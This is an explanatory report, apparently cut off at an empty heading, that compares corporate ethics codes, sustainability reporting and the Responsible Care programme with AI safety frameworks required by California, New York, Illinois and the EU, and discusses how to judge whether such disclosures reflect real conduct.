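# What ESG reporting and corporate ethics codes teach about disclosing AI safety frameworks

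## Sustainability reports, ethics codes and AI safety frameworks

A safety framework is a policy in which an AI developer sets out how it will identify, assess and limit catastrophic risks from its most capable models. Anthropic published the first in September 2023. By December 2026, California required such a document by law, New York and Illinois had set dates to require one, and the European Union had a code of practice centered on one. The rules cover frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models.

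Companies were writing comparable documents long before AI safety frameworks existed. An ethics code sets out a company's rules for its directors, officers and employees, such as when to refuse a gift, how to declare a conflict of interest and whom to tell about fraud. It is nominally written for employees, but prosecutors, judges and investors read it too. A sustainability report describes a company's environmental, social and governance (ESG) performance for investors, customers and campaigners, and includes figures such as emissions and workplace accidents. The main readers of a safety framework are governments, business customers and outside researchers.

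Ethics codes and AI safety frameworks mostly contain promises about future conduct, whereas a sustainability report mostly describes the past year. Its nearest AI equivalent is the report, including safety test results, that a developer publishes with a new model.

### Ethics codes, 1991 to 2003

Many large American companies adopted ethics codes before any law mentioned them, often after a bribery or procurement scandal. The US Sentencing Commission gave companies a stronger reason to have one in November 1991, when its guidelines for sentencing organisations took effect. A judge starts from a base fine and multiplies it by a range that depends on a culpability score. The score starts at 5, and a company with an effective programme to prevent and detect violations of law could have 3 points taken off. With a base fine of $10 million, that reduction lowers the range of possible fines from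 $10–20 million to $4–8 million.

The Commission listed seven minimum elements of such a programme, starting with written standards. Judges were supposed to ask whether the whole programme worked, but a written code was the cheapest element to produce and the easiest to show to a court.

The guidelines rewarded codes without requiring them. Congress added a disclosure duty in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, after the energy company Enron and the telecoms company WorldCom collapsed. Enron had a 64-page code of ethics, but its board had waived the conflict-of-interest rules so that the chief financial officer, Andrew Fastow, could run partnerships that did business with the company. Section 406 of the Act therefore directed the Securities and Exchange Commission to make listed companies disclose whether they had a code for their senior financial officers, explain why if they had none, and promptly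 disclose any change or waiver. The Act still did not require a code, but in 2003 the New York Stock Exchange and Nasdaq made one covering all directors, officers and employees a condition of listing.

### Sustainability reports, 1997 to 2025

Sustainability reporting began outside government. Ceres, a coalition of investors and environmental groups formed around the time of the 1989 Exxon Valdez oil spill, founded the Global Reporting Initiative (GRI) in 1997 with the Tellus Institute, a Boston research organisation. They wanted companies to report their environmental performance in a common format, as they already did their finances. The GRI issued its first guidelines in 2000. Companies chose whether to use them and, largely, which indicators to report. Rating agencies and investment funds then began to use the reports to score companies, which gave managers a reason to publish them.

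Governments were slow to make sustainability reporting compulsory. France was among the first to require social and environmental information from listed companies, under a 2001 law. A 2014 EU directive extended a loose version of the duty to large listed companies, banks and insurers with more than 500 employees. Its 2022 successor, the Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive, added detailed standards and an outside check, and the European Commission expected it to cover about 50,000 companies. Most of them never had to report under it. In December 2025 EU lawmakers agreed to limit the duty to companies with more than 1,000 employees and €450 million in turnover. The International Sustainability Standards Board, set up in 2021 to write standards for reporting to investors, issued its first two in 2023, which national regulators could choose to adopt.

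### Safety frameworks, 2023 to 2026

Safety frameworks went from voluntary policy to legal duty in a little over two years. In 2023 METR (then called ARC Evals), a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, proposed responsible scaling policies. Under such a policy, a developer promises that if a model reaches a stated capability, such as giving a novice substantial help with a biological weapon, the developer will have stated safeguards in place before going further. Anthropic adopted one in September 2023, OpenAI followed in December with its Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024.

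That same month, at a summit in Seoul, leading AI companies promised to publish frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. These promises, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, carry no penalty. CSIS, a Washington think tank, compares them with eight other sets of rules and proposals in *Toward a Federal Framework*. The paper counts twenty signatories, places the commitments among the two lightest of the nine sets, and suggests that they reflect weeks of negotiation with the companies.

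Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* describes the law as the first state statute specifically on the safety and transparency of frontier AI. California's governor signed it a year after vetoing a heavier bill, SB 1047, in September 2024. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut a model down entirely and would have placed duties on companies that rent out computing power. SB 53 contains neither provision. The legislature's stated reason for SB 53, in the text of the Act reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), was that the major developers already published frameworks voluntarily, but "not all developers are providing reporting that is consistent and sufficient". According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, the sponsors narrowed the bill to answer opponents by raising the revenue threshold for the heavier duties from $100 million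 to $500 million.

CSIS finds that the state bills that mirrored industry practice became law, while the most demanding ones failed. The statutory list of topics a framework must cover is therefore largely the companies' own. The list can be used to check whether a framework omits a topic, but it is weak evidence that the topics are the right ones.

State legislation also influences companies' frameworks. OpenAI released its Frontier Governance Framework on the day the Illinois House passed that state's bill. Mondaq reports that OpenAI expressly designed the framework to match the three states' requirements.

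### What developers must publish, as of December 2026

The three state laws share most of their wording. Each covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning, and places its heavier duties only on a "large frontier developer", whose revenue, combined with that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. Each defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight; or a model that evades the control of its developer or user.

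| Rule | Who must publish | What they must publish | From when |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Large frontier developers; smaller frontier developers publish basic model facts only | Safety framework; transparency report with each new or substantially modified model | January 1, 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | As in California | As in California, with the framework "in detail" | January 1, 2027 |
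| Illinois SB 315 | As in California | As in California, with risk summaries in machine-readable form | Framework: January 1, 2028. Transparency reports: probably January 1, 2027 |
| EU Code of Practice | Companies that signed it and offer models with "systemic risk" | Summaries of the framework and of model reports, where needed to assess or reduce risk | Underlying duties: August 2, 2025. Commission enforcement: August 2, 2026 |

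In California a large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework that describes its approach to ten topics. The codified text in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* lists them:

- use of national and international standards and industry best practice
- thresholds for deciding that a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk
- mitigations, chosen on the basis of those assessments
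- review of both before the developer deploys a model or uses it extensively in-house
- use of third parties to assess risks and mitigations
- updates to the framework and what triggers them
- security of unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model
- response to critical safety incidents
- internal governance
- risks from the developer's own use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight

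The developer must review the framework at least once a year and, within 30 days of any material change, publish the new version with a justification. The duty to publish changes resembles the Sarbanes-Oxley rule on waivers.

The statute leaves the substance of nearly all this to the company. It requires a developer to describe the thresholds and mitigations it uses, but does not prescribe any. New York State Senate's *S. 8828* is slightly more demanding, since the framework must describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each topic, while California's must describe how the developer "approaches" it. The bill does not define how much detail is enough, but the new state office that will administer the law has the power to make rules and may define it.

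Developers publish a transparency report with each model, separately from the framework. Any frontier developer must give the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and general restrictions, along with the developer's website and a means of contact. A large frontier developer must also summarise its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results, the role of outside evaluators, and any other steps it took to follow its framework. Developers can include this information in a model card or system card, technical documents that many already publish at launch.

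These laws limit what the public will see in two ways. First, a developer may redact whatever it must to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, as long as it describes and justifies the redactions as far as those concerns allow and keeps the full text for five years. Second, a developer doesn't have to publish a transparency report for a model it uses only in-house, because the laws define "deploy" to cover only models made available to outsiders. For in-house use, the developer sends the state a confidential summary of any risk assessment, normally every three months, and California and New York both exempt these summaries from their public-records laws. A developer can choose a different reasonable schedule by giving written notice in California, but in New York the state office has to agree to it.

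Several summaries confuse the dates of California's and New York's frontier AI laws. California's SB 53 has applied since January 1, 2026, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). New York's governor signed a first version of the RAISE Act in December 2025 and the final one on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), so descriptions written before then may cover duties that no longer exist. Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026) reports that the state opened a registration portal on November 10, 2026. Large developers have until January 1, 2027 to register, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, and the publication duties begin that day.

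Sources give different start dates for the Illinois duties. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*, a trade-press report of November 2026, describes overlapping transparency and reporting duties in New York and Illinois from the start of 2027. The Illinois Act does take effect then, but Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* dates the framework duty to January 1, 2028, along with an annual independent audit that neither California nor New York requires. Lawyers differ over when the duty to publish transparency reports begins. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) lists it among the duties that begin in 2028. The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), the bill's text as of May, attaches the 2028 date to the framework and the audit but not to the reports, and Morrison Foerster gives no separate date for the reports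 in its summary of the signed Act. The earlier date therefore looks like the better reading. The difference may matter little in practice, since any developer that California and New York cover will be publishing such reports anyway.

The EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to assess and reduce that risk. They can show compliance by following the voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025. The Act presumes systemic risk when a model is trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. (Mondaq imprecisely gives this as the threshold for general-purpose models as such.) The Commission can also designate smaller models as having systemic risk. CSIS notes that the European rules cover a wider range of risks than the American ones, including large-scale manipulation and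 violations of rights.

However, the Code requires less publication than the states do. Signatories give their framework and a report on each model to the Commission's AI Office, but they have to publish only summaries, and only to the extent necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risk. CSIS lists publication among four obligations common to all nine regimes it compares, which is broadly true but obscures how conditional the European requirement is.

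No US federal law had replaced the state rules by late November 2026, though Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026) notes that the incoming congressional majorities had promised legislation.

### Terms for judging a document

This report borrows the term "boilerplate" from ESG reporting and corporate ethics codes. It means wording so general that it would fit almost any company and rules out almost nothing, such as "We are committed to developing AI responsibly." By contrast, "We will not release a model that passes this test until an outside team has tried and failed to break its safeguards" is specific enough that somebody could catch the company breaking the promise.

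Decoupling is a gap between a formal policy, adopted to satisfy outsiders, and what the organisation does. The sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan wrote the classic account of it in 1977. Enron is an example, because its board waived the company's own conflict-of-interest rules. A policy can be decoupled even if everything in it is true, since a company may accurately describe its risk committee while its executives decide release dates outside that committee.

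Greenwashing, by contrast, means misleading people into thinking that a company's environmental performance is better than it is. Volkswagen did this when it advertised "clean diesel" cars whose software ran the full emission controls only during official tests. Safety-washing means misleading people in the same way about AI safety work. A developer would be safety-washing if it promoted a model as "rigorously safety-tested" after testing it for offensive language but not for help with weapons.

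A fact is material if it matters enough to a report's readers that the company must disclose it. Under American securities law, this means a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider the fact important, as with a fire that halts most of a company's production. European sustainability rules add a second test, the company's effect on people and the environment, so a polluted river can be material even if it never costs shareholders anything. The state AI laws forbid "materially false or misleading" statements and require notice of a "material modification", but neither California's nor New York's includes the term in its list of definitions. Since investors are not the main audience of a safety framework, it is unclear whose judgement of importance should count.

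Assurance is an independent practitioner's stated conclusion on whether a report or practice meets set criteria. Its two standard levels are limited and reasonable assurance. In limited assurance, the practitioner states only that they noticed nothing wrong. For a company's carbon emissions, they might conduct interviews and compare the figures with last year's. In reasonable assurance, the practitioner gives an opinion that the figures are right and does more testing to support it, such as tracing a sample of the figures back to fuel bills and meter readings.

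In research on disclosure, a counter-account is a check of a company's report against independent sources to find what the report left out. For example, a campaign group might compare a mining company's report with court records and local news. Real effects are changes that a disclosure duty causes in a company's conduct, as opposed to its reporting. For example, a company might replace an old boiler because it must publish its emissions.

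### Why compare them, and where the comparison may fail

Companies write their own sustainability reports, ethics codes and AI safety frameworks, and they benefit from them. Under the state AI laws, a company also sets the thresholds against which others will judge it. Outsiders can seldom check the claims, because the evidence is in internal emails, factory records or unreleased models. They have still rewarded the documents, or promised to: a company with a compliance programme can get a lower fine, and a company with a sustainability report can get a better ESG score. The rewards for safety frameworks are harder to measure, but a developer can point to its published framework when a regulator or a large customer asks about risk, and the California and New York legislatures have both called publishing frameworks an industry best practice. A company can therefore gain from a good document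 whether or not its conduct is good, and researchers have had decades to study how companies respond to that incentive.

The comparison could still mislead for several reasons, which need testing at each step. Research on codes and sustainability reports draws on hundreds or thousands of companies, whereas very few develop frontier models; Mondaq cites a projection of about 30 models above the 10^26 threshold by 2027. Catastrophic AI risk also has no agreed unit like the tonne of carbon dioxide equivalent used for emissions. The laws define how large a harm must be to count, at 50 people or $1 billion, but provide no way to measure how likely it is. Workplace injuries and oil spills happen often enough to compare with what companies reported, while the harms that frameworks address are rare and extreme, so a developer with poor safeguards may have a clean record for years. Models also change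 faster than factories, and a framework that a developer reviews once a year may cover several generations of them. Finally, some of the details readers would most want, such as how a tester got a model to help with a pathogen, are too dangerous to publish. Developers therefore have a legitimate reason to withhold information, which a company reporting on its water use seldom has.

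## What the existence of a document proves

Whether a published safety framework is a reason to think better of its developer depends on why companies publish such documents. In *Sustainability reports as simulacra?*, Boiral (2013) sets out the two main explanations researchers have offered for why companies publish sustainability reports.

Signalling theory, which accounting researchers usually call voluntary disclosure theory, applies when outsiders cannot see a company's good work. If a refinery has spent heavily on stopping leaks, investors will treat it like any other refinery until it tells them. The company therefore publishes details that a leakier rival could not match. If this theory is right, the companies that disclose the most perform best.

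According to legitimacy theory, a company needs the public and the authorities to keep tolerating it, so after a spill or a scandal it publishes more to win back their goodwill. If the theory is right, the companies that disclose the most are the ones under the most pressure, often because of a poor record.

The history of industry codes fits legitimacy theory better. Nash, in a National Academies volume on environmental policy, observes that trade associations have imposed environmental codes on their members only in industries that citizens and government saw as untrustworthy, inherently unsafe or lacking in self-control. Her main example is the American chemical industry. The share of the public with a favourable opinion of it fell from 30% to 14% between 1980 and 1990, according to King and Lenox in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*. In October 1989 its main trade association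 launched Responsible Care, a programme of environmental and safety codes that every member had to adopt.

Safety frameworks could fit either theory. Anthropic published its policy before anyone required one, as signalling theory would predict, but many other developers first promised theirs at a government summit.

### When publication is informative

An outsider usually can't tell why a company published a document, but can ask whether publishing it would be harder or riskier for a careless company than for a careful one.

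Suppose that a reputation for care is worth an amount B to a developer, in sales, recruitment or lighter regulation, and that writing and publishing a framework costs W. A careful developer already does what it promises, so W is nearly its whole cost, and it publishes if B is greater than W. A careless developer also pays W, but it runs a risk p that somebody will catch it breaking its promises, which would cost it L. It publishes only if B is greater than W + pL. Publication therefore separates the careful from the careless only when

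W < B < W + pL.

A high W doesn't distinguish careful developers from careless ones, because both bear it. If a good framework takes a law firm six months to write, small companies may give up, but rich careless ones won't. The difference comes from pL, the expected loss from breaking a promise. It is zero for boilerplate, because nobody could show that the developer had broken it. It is close to zero if the promise is precise but concerns tests that no outsider can see, or if a breach would become public but do the developer no harm.

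In practice some careless companies will publish and some careful ones won't, so publishing makes it more likely that a company is careful but doesn't prove it. In an invented example, 40 of 100 developers are careful and 60 are careless. Publishing takes little effort and looks good, so 95% of the careful developers and 80% of the careless ones do it. Later a law requires all 100 to publish, and an outsider tests the content of each framework. 80% of the careful developers pass, as do 20% of the careless ones.

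| What the outsider knows about a developer | Careful developers | Careless developers | Chance that it is careful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40 | 60 | 40% |
| It published voluntarily | 38 | 48 | 44% |
| It chose not to publish | 2 | 12 | 14% |
| It published because the law requires it | 40 | 60 | 40% |
| Its framework passed the content test | 32 | 12 | 73% |
| Its framework failed the content test | 8 | 48 | 14% |

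Bayes' rule gives the same results in odds form. The outsider starts with odds of 40 to 60 that a developer is careful, then multiplies them by the rate among careful developers divided by the rate among careless ones. For voluntary publication that ratio is 95/80, or about 1.2, which barely changes the odds. For the content test it is 80/20, or 4.

In this example nearly every developer publishes, so an outsider learns much more when a developer doesn't publish than when it does. A law that makes everyone publish removes that clue, but it gives the outsider a document to test from each of the 14 developers that would otherwise not have published.

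Voluntary publication can also lower the estimate. If pressure makes careless developers more likely to publish than careful ones, swapping the 95% and 80% rates, the estimate falls from 40% to 36%. The content test is useful only to the extent that its two pass rates differ, and that gap will shrink if careless developers learn how to write a framework that passes.

Nobody has measured these rates for AI developers. Researchers have at least measured whether companies with ethics codes or in industry programmes behave better.

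### Do companies with ethics codes behave better?

In *The Effectiveness of Business Codes* (2008), Kaptein and Schwartz reviewed 79 empirical studies of whether company codes work. Of these, 35% found that codes were effective, 16% found a weak positive relationship, 33% found no significant relationship and 14% had mixed results. Only one study found that a code could be counterproductive.

This tally gives a classroom exercise the same weight as a survey of hundreds of companies, so its percentages are less useful than the pattern behind them, which is that results depended heavily on method. Most of the studies (61%) collected people's impressions, and questionnaires generally gave more favourable results than other methods, especially when managers answered questions about codes in their own company or in business as a whole. In one 1980 survey, 91% of managers were satisfied with their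 own company's code. Kaptein and Schwartz don't consider such surveys adequate for judging whether codes work.

Only four of the 79 studies used more or less objective data on conduct. One of the most elaborate examined 485 American manufacturers and the civil actions that four federal agencies brought against them between 1973 and 1980. It found that codes had a slight but statistically insignificant effect on lawbreaking. This result is hard to interpret because, as Kaptein and Schwartz note, a company that faces legal action has an extra reason to write a code. If troubled companies adopt codes more often, comparing companies with and without codes will understate any good the codes do.

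One way around this problem is to follow the same organisation over time. Kaptein had done this earlier at Schiphol, the Dutch airport, where damage to company vehicles fell by 25% in the six months after a code was introduced. That is a rare result based on something other than opinion. However, it comes from one airport over a short period, and Kaptein and Schwartz themselves warn that measurements taken soon after a code's introduction may be too rosy. (Kaptein also had a professional interest in the subject: as a director at KPMG he had helped more than 40 companies develop codes.)

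The studies show that whether a company has a code is a poor guide to how its employees behave. Most of them didn't record what was in the code, so they can't show that well-written codes fail.

Kaptein (2011), in *Toward Effective Codes*, tried to separate a code's existence from its content, how often and how well the company communicated it, and whether senior and local managers made it part of the organisation. Together these factors explained 32% of the variation in observed unethical behaviour, while the code's existence alone explained very little. The wider research remains weak. *The Ethics of Codes of Ethics*, a later critique of the field, describes many of the primary studies as poor and notes that few meta-analyses exist.

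### An experiment with software developers

Random assignment avoids the problem that troubled companies may be more likely to adopt codes. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill used it in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (2018) to test the code of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society for computing. They recruited 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers and asked each to imagine joining a company as lead developer. They told about half that the company's culture rested on strong ethical standards. They told the others that it rested on the ACM code, showed them a short version and gave them a link to the full text.

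Everyone then answered the same 11 dilemmas, drawn from real cases and an earlier study, by choosing one of two actions or "unsure". In one, a developer could take data home on a personal hard drive to keep working, or stay late at the office. Among the professionals, 5 of the 49 who had seen the code chose to take the data home, as did 6 of the 56 who hadn't. Seeing the code made no statistically significant difference on any of the 11 dilemmas, for students or professionals. Excluding the students who had barely looked at the code didn't change that result.

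The experiment is limited evidence about company documents. Participants read the code once, for an imaginary employer that could not dismiss them, and the comparison group had also heard that the company valued ethics. The groups were so small that the researchers could easily have missed a small effect. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that having people read a good text is enough to change their decisions.

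Real events may have had more influence. One dilemma resembled the Volkswagen emissions scandal. None of the 19 students who mentioned recognising it said they would build software to cheat the test, while some of the others said they would. But the researchers hadn't randomly assigned knowledge of the scandal, so students who follow such news may have been more cautious to begin with.

### Responsible Care

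The chemical industry's programme resembles today's AI safety frameworks more closely than most ethics codes do. Its six codes contained more than 100 management practices, but companies set their own targets. The pollution code, for instance, required an "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but didn't specify an amount. Each member assessed its own progress every year and sent the results, signed by its chief executive, to the trade association. When King and Lenox published their study in 2000, the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

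King and Lenox could test the programme because a separate federal rule had required American factories to report their toxic emissions since 1987. They studied 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted far more than a pound of rubbing alcohol. They then estimated how much a plant of a given size and type would normally emit, and scored each plant by how far its emissions were above or below that estimate.

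Members started out dirtier than non-members, even compared with similar plants, but the correlation was weak, at about 0.08. Most early members hadn't chosen the programme individually, since it came with membership of a trade association that dated from 1872. King and Lenox found no sign that dirty companies rushed to join afterwards.

More importantly, in King and Lenox's main analysis, members reduced their emissions, measured relative to similar plants, more slowly than non-members after 1990. When King and Lenox adjusted for fixed differences between companies, members still improved more slowly, but the difference was no longer statistically significant. They therefore advise caution about claiming that the programme made members worse, but are more confident that it did not make them improve faster.

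The industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period. At company level, non-members' annual rate of reduction rose by about 11 percentage points after 1990, while members' rose by about 2. An outsider who credited the programme with the industry's progress would have credited the wrong companies. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have helped indirectly, by drawing public attention to non-members.

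They also suggest why the members progressed more slowly. Without a common code, each company would respond to public pressure in its own way, and outsiders could learn something from the differences. A common code hides those differences behind what they call a "smoke screen". A poor performer then looks like everyone else, and after an accident it can argue that it was following accepted practice. The ten topics that California requires in every safety framework could have the same effect if developers cover them in similar-looking text.

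The study has weaknesses, since its models explain less than 7% of the variation in improvement and members may have reported their emissions more carefully, which would make them look dirtier than they were. But later work supports its main finding. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) studied 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001, using statistical methods designed to correct for which companies joined. They estimate that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to comparable plants. Economists still disagree about voluntary environmental programmes in general, and Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) list studies that found some of them quite effective.

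Economists who compared member and non-member plants over the same years estimated, however, that Responsible Care membership reduced industrial accidents, although one method gave a reduction more than four times as large as another. Membership may therefore have been some evidence of a better accident record, even though it was little or no evidence of lower pollution. The accident finding matters for AI because the harms that safety frameworks address resemble accidents more than steady emissions.

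### Credit for having the right documents

Outsiders have often rewarded companies for a policy without finding out whether it worked. The best-documented example comes from American employment law. After the Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination at work, employers adopted anti-harassment policies, grievance procedures and formal evaluations, none of which Congress had prescribed. Edelman, Krieger and colleagues, in *When organizations rule*, argue that these structures became symbols of compliance, first inside companies and later in the courts. They call this "legal endogeneity" because the organisations a law regulates end up shaping what judges think the law requires.

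Two of the same researchers, Linda Krieger and Lauren Edelman, later co-wrote *When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose* (Krieger, Best and Edelman, 2015), which analysed a representative sample of federal judges' opinions from the first 35 years after the Act. Some judges treated having a policy or procedure as evidence that the employer had not discriminated, without seriously examining whether it worked. Employers were much more likely to win those cases.

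The judges may still have reached the right result in some cases. Employers with proper grievance procedures may discriminate less, which would make the procedures some evidence in the employer's favor. But a judge who never asks whether anyone upheld a complaint can't tell a working procedure from one that exists only on paper. The judges could have asked for the complaint files, which most readers of a company policy can't do.

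Sustainability reporting had an explicit grading system with the same weakness. From 2006 the Global Reporting Initiative let companies declare an "application level" for their reports. Level C required a company to report on at least 10 performance indicators and level B on at least 20. Level A required a response to every core indicator, though a company could respond by explaining why it had left one out. A plus sign meant someone outside the company had provided assurance on the report.

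The levels measured how much of the list a company had covered. A mining company with rising deaths could earn an A by reporting them in full, while a safer competitor that reported on fewer topics could get a C. That is reasonable for a measure of disclosure, but the grades looked like marks for performance. Researchers sometimes read them similarly. Boiral explains that, under signalling theory, a company with a higher level should be more committed to sustainability. His study found that even A and A+ reports omitted most of the serious bad news about their companies. The Global Reporting Initiative dropped the levels in its 2013 guidelines.

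Scoring AI developers on how many statutory topics their frameworks cover has the same problem, because a developer can cover all ten with a paragraph each. Such a score can identify a framework that omits, say, the security of model weights, but a full score is little reason to think that the weights are secure.

Official praise can also continue after contrary evidence appears. The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) reported the chemical industry's reply to King and Lenox. A spokesman pointed out that the United Nations summit in Johannesburg had just recognised Responsible Care as a leading initiative of its kind. His better answer was that the industry had modernised its management system and introduced a security programme with outside verification.

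### The best case for publishing

A document's existence is weak evidence about a company's conduct, but once the company has published a promise, other people can use it.

Employees are best placed to hold a company to its own rules. McNamara and colleagues, summarising earlier research, note that a code gives employees a reason to refuse to act unethically. If an engineer at an AI company thinks a launch is premature, and the company's framework requires a test that nobody has run, she can object that the company is about to break its own rule. That objection is harder to dismiss than a personal worry about risk.

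A written rule also makes departures from it easier to see. Because Enron's code prohibited conflicts of interest, the board had to waive the rule before the chief financial officer could run his partnerships, and the waiver left a record for investigators. Without a code, the same arrangement might have looked like an ordinary business judgement. A company can still avoid leaving a record, for example by deciding that an exception doesn't count as a waiver.

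For outside critics, Responsible Care is the most encouraging example. It had a public membership list and a public promise to reduce pollution, so King and Lenox could check whether members kept that promise. In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King cites a federal government report that credits their research with a direct role in improving the programme. In 2005 the programme made independent certification compulsory for all participants, according to *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*. A weak document thus helped to produce a stronger one, but this took more than a decade, and the critics could not have done their work without emissions data that the government had forced companies to publish.

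Some researchers go further and argue that having a code matters more than what is in it. They based this on a survey of 766 American workers, described by Kaptein and Schwartz, in which the 465 whose companies had a code reported more ethical behaviour around them than the 301 whose companies had none. However, the survey measured perceptions, and companies with codes may differ from those without in other ways, such as size.

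Publishing a document without other support can also do harm. The one negative study in Kaptein and Schwartz's review, by the Ethics Resource Center in 1994, found that a code on its own worsened employees' perceptions of ethics at work, while a code supported by ethics training and an ethics office improved them. This is plausibly because employees can see whether managers take a code seriously, and become cynical when managers don't.

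### Three questions from the Justice Department

American prosecutors consider a company's compliance programme when they decide whether to charge the company and what penalty to seek. Nearly every large company can produce a programme on paper, so prosecutors have had to test for more than its existence. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* (2024) directs them to ask whether the programme is well designed, whether the company applies it earnestly and in good faith, with enough resources and authority for it to function, and whether it works in practice.

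A well-designed programme in this sense is specific to the company. Utah State University's *US DOJ Evaluation “Hallmarks Summary”* explains that a programme should be able to detect the kinds of misconduct most likely in the company's line of business. A bank's programme should therefore concentrate on different risks from a drug maker's, and one that suits both equally well is probably boilerplate.

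The same three questions work for a safety framework with little change:

| Justice Department question | Equivalent for a safety framework | Where to find the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Is it well designed? | Does it cover the serious harms that this developer's models could cause? Does it set thresholds that a model could actually cross, and specify what the developer will then do? | Mostly the published text |
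| Does it have the resources and authority to function? | Do the testers have enough staff, computing power and time before a launch? Can they delay it? Who can overrule them? | Budgets, staffing, internal rules and interviews, with a little in the text |
| Does it work in practice? | Has a test result ever changed or delayed a release? Have the safeguards withstood outside attack? What did the developer change after an incident? | Test records, release decisions, incident reports and outside evaluations |

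In the earlier example of a promise not to release a model until an outside team has failed to break its safeguards, the design question is whether the promise is clear and addresses a real danger. The resources question is whether the team had two days or two months, and whether anyone would have listened if it had broken the safeguards. Answering the last question requires knowing what the team found and what the developer did about it.

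The questions about resources and practice are harder to answer for AI than for corporate crime. Prosecutors can demand internal emails, and they usually investigate after something has gone wrong, so they can trace at least one known failure back through the compliance programme. Most readers of a safety framework have no power to demand evidence, and they can't infer much from a clean record because catastrophes are so rare. Near misses, failed tests and delayed releases are more useful evidence.

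Prosecutors also consider what managers encourage. The U.S. Department of Justice's 2020 edition quotes its manual on whether management enforces the programme or is "tacitly encouraging or pressuring employees to engage in misconduct". An AI developer could put similar pressure on its staff by announcing a launch date before they finish testing for dangerous capabilities. Outsiders could sometimes spot this by comparing the announcement with the test dates in the model's transparency report, if the developer includes them. For most other questions about resources and practice, they need access to the company, since they can judge only part of a framework's design from the published text.

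## Testing a document for boilerplate and omissions

An outsider who wants a content test that careful developers pass more often than careless ones can start by asking whether each sentence in the document would also fit a competitor, and what would count as breaking each promise. To find out what the document omits, the outsider has to look in news reports, court records and government files.

### Would the sentence fit a competitor?

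To apply the similarity test, a reader deletes the company's name from a sentence in its document and considers whether a competitor could publish the sentence unchanged. If so, the sentence is probably boilerplate.

Sarbanes-Oxley gave researchers a chance to try the test on ethics codes. The SEC believed that codes should vary from company to company and let each company decide what to include. Accounting researchers then examined the 2004 codes of 75 American firms in five industries, using plagiarism-detection software. The codes had converged on the same content and often the same wording, and much of that wording limited how far the code bound anyone. An employee at one company said that when codes became compulsory, her chief executive told her to find out what other companies were doing and put together something similar.

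The sections on financial reporting were an exception. They too contained legal boilerplate, but they also gave employees concrete, emphatic guidance about keeping honest accounts. The researchers concluded that companies had understood the scandals as accounting frauds rather than as a wider failure of ethics. Sarbanes-Oxley may also have contributed. It made chief executives and finance chiefs certify their companies' accounts, with criminal penalties for knowingly certifying false ones, which gave them a personal reason to want staff to know exactly what the rules were.

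Forster, Loughran and McDonald made a larger comparison in 2009, and their data are in Notre Dame's *Code of Ethics Data*. They collected the codes of S&P 500 companies and a separate sample from small firms, then searched for sentences that appeared in more than one code. They found many, and a few codes were essentially identical. They distinguished standard legal wording, which lawyers often have to repeat, from what a company claims are its own values, which it should be able to describe in its own words.

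Length is a poor substitute for the similarity test because codes can get longer without becoming any less alike, for example if every company adds a similar page on bribery. Later work on the same kind of data found that the average code in a sample of S&P 500 companies grew by 29%, or about 1,760 words, between 2008 and 2019, and that words such as "bribery", "bullying" and "human rights" became much more common.

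The test is easy to run on safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) quotes a line from xAI's framework: "xAI seriously considers safety and security while developing and advancing AI models." Any developer could publish that sentence after changing the name. Amazon's framework, by contrast, requires the team that tests for dangerous capabilities to report any result above a threshold to the senior vice president responsible for developing the model, the chief security officer and legal counsel. A rival would have to rewrite that sentence to fit its own management, and an investigator could ask the listed recipients whether they had received the report.

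The similarity test errs mainly by flagging shared wording that has substance. The three state laws define catastrophic risk in nearly the same words, so the frameworks that companies write for them should too. If every developer promised to publish its test results a week before each release, that sentence would fail the similarity test in every framework, even though the promise would be strong. The test can also pass vague intentions if a company describes them in original language.

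An outsider can reduce these errors by excluding statutory definitions and using the test only to pick out shared sentences for a closer look, mainly to see whether anyone could catch a company breaking them.

### What would count as a breach?

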